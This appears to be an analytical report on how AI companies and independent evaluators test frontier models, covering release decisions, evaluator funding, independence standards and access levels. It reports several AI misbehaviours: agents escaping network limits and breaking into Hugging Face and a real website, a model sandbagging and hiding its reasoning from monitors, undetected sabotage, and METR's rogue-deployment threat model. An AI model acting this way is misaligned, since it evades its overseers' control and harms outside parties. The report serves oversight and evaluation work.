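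At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, alignment researchers look for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and a Safeguards team works on protections against misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 left the final decision on release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Naming an officer makes clear who is responsible, but Kaplan was also one of the people in charge of building the models.

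Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety team that develops and runs tests for dangerous capabilities. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google said that staff outside the model's development team also run tests to inform release decisions. The developers see only general findings, not the prompts, so they can't tune the model to the test. When a model approaches a dangerous capability, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires a response plan, which corporate bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review and approve.

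The three companies don't give team sizes in these documents and say little about whom the team heads report to. An outsider therefore can't tell how many people tested a given model, or whether the testers' managers were also responsible for launching it.

### How a score becomes a decision

Test scores inform the decision to release a model but don't trigger it automatically. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new tier of risk. A low score can help rule that out. Because a high score doesn't prove the model has reached that tier, staff also consider expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and how sound the tests were before making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not show that the model was below it.

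The risks are severe, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says that if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, it will not deploy the model without adding safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such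 targets when given only a broad goal.

The suspicion alone led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and to start monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a "High" model before release, and for a "Critical" model during development too, whatever the release plans.

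Its testers then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the testers built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

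The safeguards had to guard against both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' refusals on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

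The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did this work, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

So test results did interrupt a major project, and the testers deserve credit for not relying on a perfect score that might have come from contamination. The last step is much harder to assess. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Letting 8.5% of such requests through may be acceptable if the filters and monitoring behind the refusals catch most of them, but outsiders can't tell how much the Safety Advisory Group relied on this. OpenAI first told the public that the model was Critical two days before the release, in the same announcement in which it said it considered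 the safeguards sufficient.

### The reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out reviews for each stage on the way to a model's release. A model can't move to the next stage until a safety review has covered the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

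| Move | Checks beforehand | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model; replays of past internal coding sessions; the same misuse filters as for the public | The model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems |
| Staff use to release | Further alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on the safeguards; a second look at alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models | Many more users and tasks, including users who want to cause harm |

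The first of these reviews is arguably more important. OpenAI describes the start of staff use as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at either point, but doesn't always do so.

OpenAI eventually wants safety cases to support release decisions. In September it published early guidelines for safety cases, covering technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Until that framework exists, reviewers have no settled public standard for judging whether a safety case is too weak.

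The company also has to notice when a judgement turns out to be wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. A central system now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the September delay came after a person had begun the review, and a faster stop helps only once someone orders it. OpenAI has therefore also made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

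Decisions about what to test and report continue after release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added results for the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and may do so earlier after a serious incident.

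### What insiders know and what weakens their judgement

Internal testers can start while a model is still in training, compare many checkpoints and ask the people who trained it why its behaviour changed. They also have data that few outsiders could obtain. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. In this simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Real tasks are probably a better guide to a model's ordinary behaviour than invented ones, and a model is less likely to recognise them as a test.

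Launch dates can reduce this advantage. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That is plausible for tests with fixed questions, which software can run overnight, but less so for expert red-teaming or reading transcripts, which are limited by people's time.

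Employees are also checking claims that their employer wants to make. Honest employees may still give a borderline result the benefit of the doubt, particularly when a negative finding would delay colleagues' work. Google reduces this problem by using separate testers with hidden prompts, but those testers still work for Google. A warning can also get lost inside a company, as one did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

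David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told US public radio that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

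Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relayed quotations from TechCrunch. He wants the kind of rigour that nuclear plants have. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

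Both sides can cite the events of that summer and autumn. OpenAI delayed Astra and stopped training twice, which a company with no regard for safety would be unlikely to do. But each pause in training followed an incident, the pattern Robinson criticised. The two sides disagree about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. If they do, iterative deployment finds problems that no laboratory test would, but if one could be irreversible, the company needs good evidence before it deploys.

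### Whether findings change anything

An outside finding might help employees who want to slow a launch, provided the company acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies act on such findings. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, published it on 18 November 2026. Casper's team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

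The team judged that 179 of the findings met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

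The 86% measures public accountability. The share of problems that companies left unrepaired could be much lower, because a company that quietly fixes a flaw counts as not having responded. It may have good reason to keep quiet if the details would help attackers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the American and British government institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems", but does not identify the improvements. That statement alone would probably not meet the study's definition of a response. The result also depends on how the researchers classified each finding, and it excludes any that evaluators reported only in private.

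Even if companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings without disclosing it, 77 of the 179 significant risks (43%) would still have had no adequate response. Readers of a system card can't credit a company for repairs it doesn't disclose. Casper and colleagues suggest formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

The study does not cover internal findings, and OpenAI treated two of its own differently when it released Astra. In response to the hacking results, it tightened security, delayed the release and restricted access. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and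 its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

This matters because OpenAI relied on monitoring that reasoning as one of its safeguards when it released Astra. The company reported the finding on launch day and said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating. It pointed out that the evasion occurred mostly when testers had asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Those are reasonable grounds for going ahead, but OpenAI announced no new safeguard or limit on the release in response to the finding. It did call for ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the model's written reasoning. Three months later, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed adversarial auditing as one of the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

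## Independent evaluation organisations, their staff and their funding

A company's own testers usually know its models best, but they are not independent. The outside organisations that evaluate models are much smaller than the companies whose models they test, and most concentrate on one kind of risk. Six of the best known are METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Transluce and Gray Swan.

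### What each organisation tests

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. It has mostly measured what models can do on their own, including how much AI research they can carry out. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and by 2024 it had 20 employees, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's website now lists at least 32 technical and operations staff, not counting its leaders or policy staff.

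In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

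Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. According to its *A Science of Scheming*, it found no evidence in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That month it also published a study on why visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in frontier models. The models may be better aligned, or better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. Apollo found that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their production models increases this reward-seeking. That makes good scores on scheming tests less reassuring, particularly for models that often recognise a test. Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo assessed in May, recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously studied.

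SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. It assessed GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026, and in October Anthropic named it as one of its evaluators.

Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, including in ordinary use. Its *Mental Health Behavior Report* included an evaluation of GPT-4o. Transluce also makes Docent, software for analysing what AI agents do.

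Irregular and Gray Swan are companies. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability, and a configuration error in one of its tests let a model break into a real website. Gray Swan attacks models' safeguards to see whether they hold. Outsiders can learn less about the finances of such firms because private companies generally don't have to publish accounts the way American charities do.

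### Four ways of paying for the work

Evaluators rely on donations, fees from the companies they test, free use of those companies' models, and public money. Many combine several of these. One way to compare these sources is by what an AI company could do to an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

| Way of paying | Example | What a displeased company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR, Transluce | Little directly, though its staff could stop giving if they are among the donors |
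| Fees from the tested company | Apollo Research | Hire someone else next time |
| Free tokens or computing power | METR | Withdraw them |
| Public money | METR's contract with the European AI Office | Lobby the government |

In every case, the company could also refuse to share its next model. Changing who pays does nothing about that.

**Philanthropy.** METR relies mainly on donations. Its funders include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce accepts such donations and publishes their share of its revenue. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees, 6% from OpenAI employees and nothing from the companies themselves, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

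Transluce's openness about this is admirable, but 38% is a lot. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control. Still, people who work for AI companies often own shares in them, so a damaging finding could cost the donors money, and an evaluator can see that without being told.

Other donors may have similar interests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that help set up evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an environmental inspectorate with the same ties to BP and Shell. The post's argument is about whether the public can trust the arrangement, and it does not identify a finding that a donor changed. METR's conflict-of-interest policy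 uses a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators also face attacks over their links to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Its donors tend to worry about catastrophe, which might bias evaluators towards alarm. A donor's investments might bias evaluators towards reassurance, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

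Donations can also stop, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale it will need.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and turns down other grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. It also doesn't let staff work on the evaluation of a company in which they have a financial interest.

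These rules guard well against bribery but less well against the hope of repeat business. Of the 16 pre-release assessments that Apollo lists on its website, 12 were for OpenAI. If Apollo charged its usual rate for most of them, losing OpenAI as a customer would be hard. Apollo has nonetheless published unflattering results. In May 2025, it said that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It is unclear whether paid evaluators publish as much bad news as unpaid ones, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the two groups test for different things.

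METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does receive free tokens, which it describes as "significant". Its August 2026 study of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of tokens, so an evaluator that had to pay full price might well do fewer or smaller studies. Free tokens are less corrupting than cash in one respect, because they can't be used to pay salaries. But they usually come from the company whose model is being tested, and the evaluator may have no other way to run that model.

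Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude almost anyone who tests an unreleased model, because they all depend on the developer to run it. A more workable rule would require evaluators to disclose the tokens they receive from the developer and their approximate value. Transluce's policy lets it accept computing credits if it discloses them.

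**Public money.** Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. AI companies can't easily cut off this money, but governments have their own priorities, which a new minister may change. The AI Office also oversees companies whose cooperation METR needs, so advising it could make those companies more guarded with METR. There is no sign of this so far, and several of them have since given METR more access.

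Selling products creates another conflict of interest. Transluce's policy lets it take money from AI developers for products as well as evaluations, and Apollo offers a product called Watcher on its website. An evaluator that sells a tool to a company could lose the sale if it writes a harsh report about that company, and it also has a reason to exaggerate any problem its products protect against. Neither bias is inevitable, but a rule that covers only evaluation fees would not address them.

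Some proposals would separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. A pooled fund would prevent one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding a fee, but the Forum's members are the developers, so the fund's independence would depend largely on who chose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also address companies' freedom to choose their own.

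### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that had twelve member organisations in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. The standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

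Its clauses on independence cover three matters:

- **Control (2.2).** The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy covering its independent evaluations, and put it into practice.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One item covers stakes that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator. Another asks whether anyone on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

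Clause 2.4 therefore allows many conflicts of interest as long as evaluators disclose them, and leaves readers to decide how much they matter. An evaluator can comply with the clause and still have a conflict that some readers would consider disqualifying.

In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies for access like that of senior staff, full editorial control for evaluators, no pay that depends on findings, and publication subject only to limited redactions. It cites AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and points to its early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three have close ties to the forum or have staff who signed the letter, so their adoption is weak evidence of whether the standard will spread to evaluators that rely on commercial contracts.

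METR's recent work with Anthropic suggests that evaluators lack full editorial control in practice. For its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions.

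By November, METR had won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

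### Gaps in the standard

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most detailed public criticism of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and illustrates it with an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

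The clearest gap concerns employment. The checklist covers jobs that staff hold at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier interests as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required, but an evaluator with weaker norms could have left the talks out.

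AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a company that owned part of its competitor's evaluator might benefit from a harsh report or from what the evaluator learned.

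Most of these gaps would be easy to close with a few more questions. Deciding when a conflict should disqualify someone would be harder, because many people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier companies. One compromise comes from medicine, where two American heart associations let guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain how a company's systems work but leave the judgement about risk to colleagues.

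Bak-Coleman's point about future access is more fundamental. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, regardless of who pays it or how carefully it fills in the form.

### Too few people, and reliance on goodwill

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks assessing how AI was changing research across Anthropic, one of the largest developers. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. This was far more information than evaluators could usually see before.

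Hiring more people is expensive for METR because it has to compete with AI companies on pay. In a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that METR has to follow the latest safety research closely to judge companies' arguments, so it needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. METR's independence rules probably make it harder to compete. In 2024, it required staff to sell any financial interest in companies developing the kinds of system it tests, which could mean giving up a great deal for someone leaving a successful AI company.

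Lack of time and access also limits what evaluators can test themselves. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half of what the EU's code of practice suggests, and ran only a small number of its own tests. Its preliminary assessment relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with METR's knowledge of earlier models. This was a sensible use of the time, but it meant that an error in Anthropic's figures could have passed into METR's conclusions.

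AI companies usually decide whether outside evaluation happens. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes it as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which choose to take part or commission the work themselves. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side", and that this seemed to lead to short testing windows and limited access. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, complained in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts.

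In 2024, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that METR's work with AI companies was better understood as research collaboration than as external oversight. METR now has much better access, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November 2026. But the companies offered these arrangements and can withdraw them, and an evaluator that publishes something damaging still has little protection if they do.

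### Why companies keep information confidential

AI companies limit what outsiders can see and publish for two main reasons. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It prefers to give evaluators deep access in private and let them publish evidence and conclusions. It said its redactions to METR's November report removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

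The worry about security is reasonable, because evaluators hold secrets about unreleased models and can't spend as much as the developers on protecting them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. Two months later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. In its *Update on Security*, METR (2026) concluded that nobody had obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

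Commercial confidentiality is harder to assess as a reason for redaction. Helping rivals catch up might well make AI development more dangerous, as Anthropic implies, but it would also cost Anthropic money, and the company decides which details are too sensitive to publish. Someone independent of both Anthropic and METR would have to read the redacted material to judge whether Anthropic needed to remove so much.

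## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

The access a developer gives limits what an outside evaluation of an unreleased model can find. An evaluator with the same interface as a paying customer can test whether the product's safeguards hold, but not what the model could do without them or whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved in training. In 2026 several companies let outsiders examine internal models and records. OpenAI also agreed to have some of them work in its offices, though on terms that fall well short of what its chief executive had promised.

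### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access to the model, evaluators can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also gives them some of the model's internal signals. With white-box access, they can study the model's internal workings and retrain it.

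The table divides access more finely, roughly from least to most, and adds access to staff and premises. An API is an interface that lets one program use another.

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it can test | The security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model through an API, with filters on | The safeguards stop the attacks that an ordinary user might try | A stolen login exposes an unreleased model |
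| The same model with filters off | The model refuses dangerous requests without help from the filters | A stolen login exposes a less protected model |
| A version without refusal training | The model lacks a dangerous ability | The evaluator, or a thief, could use it in an attack |
| Raw chains of thought | The model's failures were real, and not refusals or deliberate underperformance | A competitor could train its own model on leaked reasoning |
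| Internal documents and records | The company monitors the model and follows its own rules | Leaks of trade secrets and of details about the company's defences |
| The weights, or tools that work on them | Modest retraining would not bring out the ability | Someone could steal the model or tamper with it |
| Staff and premises | What the company does matches what it has written down | Evaluators may carry know-how to competitors |

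A filter is separate software that blocks a request or an answer, while refusal training changes the model itself. If a developer uses both and a tester gets no harmful answer, the tester can't tell which of them worked, or whether the model knew the answer at all. A version without refusal training would help the tester find out, but it is also the most obviously dangerous thing to hand over. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it to carry out a cyberattack.

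Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs to measure rare behaviour. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and a developer can share these as "log-probabilities". Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. An evaluator with log-probabilities can multiply together the probabilities of the tokens in that answer and get the figure from a single run. This works for only one exact wording, and a model that reasons first may reach the same answer by many routes, so the reduction in attempts is smaller in practice. Sharing log-probabilities can also expose trade secrets, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, someone could analyse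 them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Evaluators can do white-box work without their own copy of the weights. The company can keep the weights on its machines and let evaluators run some analyses through a controlled interface, which is called structured access. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, might allow deeper work without exposing secrets. For now, they require all parties to be online at once, and tools of this kind are still too inefficient for very large computations.

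The rows of the table aren't strictly cumulative, because an evaluator might interview staff without having access to the weights. Deep access also doesn't help much if it lasts only three days. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hardly enough time to design a new test, run it, find its flaws and run it again.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels, which they match to the EU code of practice's standards for "appropriate" access:

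| Level | What it includes | Term in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes | Step-changes in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the result |

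A shared vocabulary like this would help, since a system card could then state the access level in a few characters. The borrowed terms are unfortunate, though, because "best practice" describes the least access. Matching access to risk is also somewhat circular, because the developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may look. A developer that underestimates the danger will also give outsiders too little access to correct the mistake.

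### Security controls

Companies often cite security when they limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make this discussion more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google, one of the companies whose secrets are at stake, supported the project.

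The RUSI team lists seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and persistent access. It gives each risk an indicative severity for each of six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. It then proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls for each risk and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

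Addressing specific security risks is more useful than arguing about whether access is safe in general. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, for example. Keys that expire quickly and have a low spending cap would reduce the risk from such thefts without limiting what METR could learn about a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms on the company's premises for reading sensitive documents.

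Security is therefore a good reason to control access but a weaker reason to refuse it. But company staff have to set up and supervise the controls, often just before a launch. It is even harder to control what evaluators remember. An evaluator who has worked at two rival companies may unintentionally pass on to the second what they learned at the first.

Tests can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the developer or the evaluator. In the accident at Irregular, the model that broke into a real website also found and used credentials to operate it, according to OpenAI. Stricter protection of the developer's secrets would not have prevented that.

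### From testing a model to assessing a company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model. Even with full access to the finished model and unlimited time, evaluators can't learn from testing it whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, or what staff do when they see something worrying.

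METR tried to answer them in a pilot and published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR assessed the companies over a set period, 16 February to 16 March, instead of waiting for a model release.

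METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

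Two months later, OpenAI's agents set up their unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. People had started those agents for a test, so the incident was not quite what METR had described, but it makes the warning look reasonable.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required company approval for certain reports.

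METR is unusually frank about the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

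METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. But a regulator or customer would probably want to know which of the four companies was worst at monitoring its agents, and METR wrote the report in a way that makes this hard to tell. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. That is a sensible reason for METR to be tactful, but it also gives the public a reason to want an assessor that depends less on the companies' goodwill.

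METR's November assessment of Anthropic examined a single company in more depth. Testing a model could not have shown how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because that depends on how people there work. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some people in the field fear that AI may soon build more powerful AI without human help.

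The disclosure terms had also improved since May, when readers had to trust METR's judgement about which redactions mattered. In November, METR could at least list the important evidence it was not free to discuss.

### The September pledges

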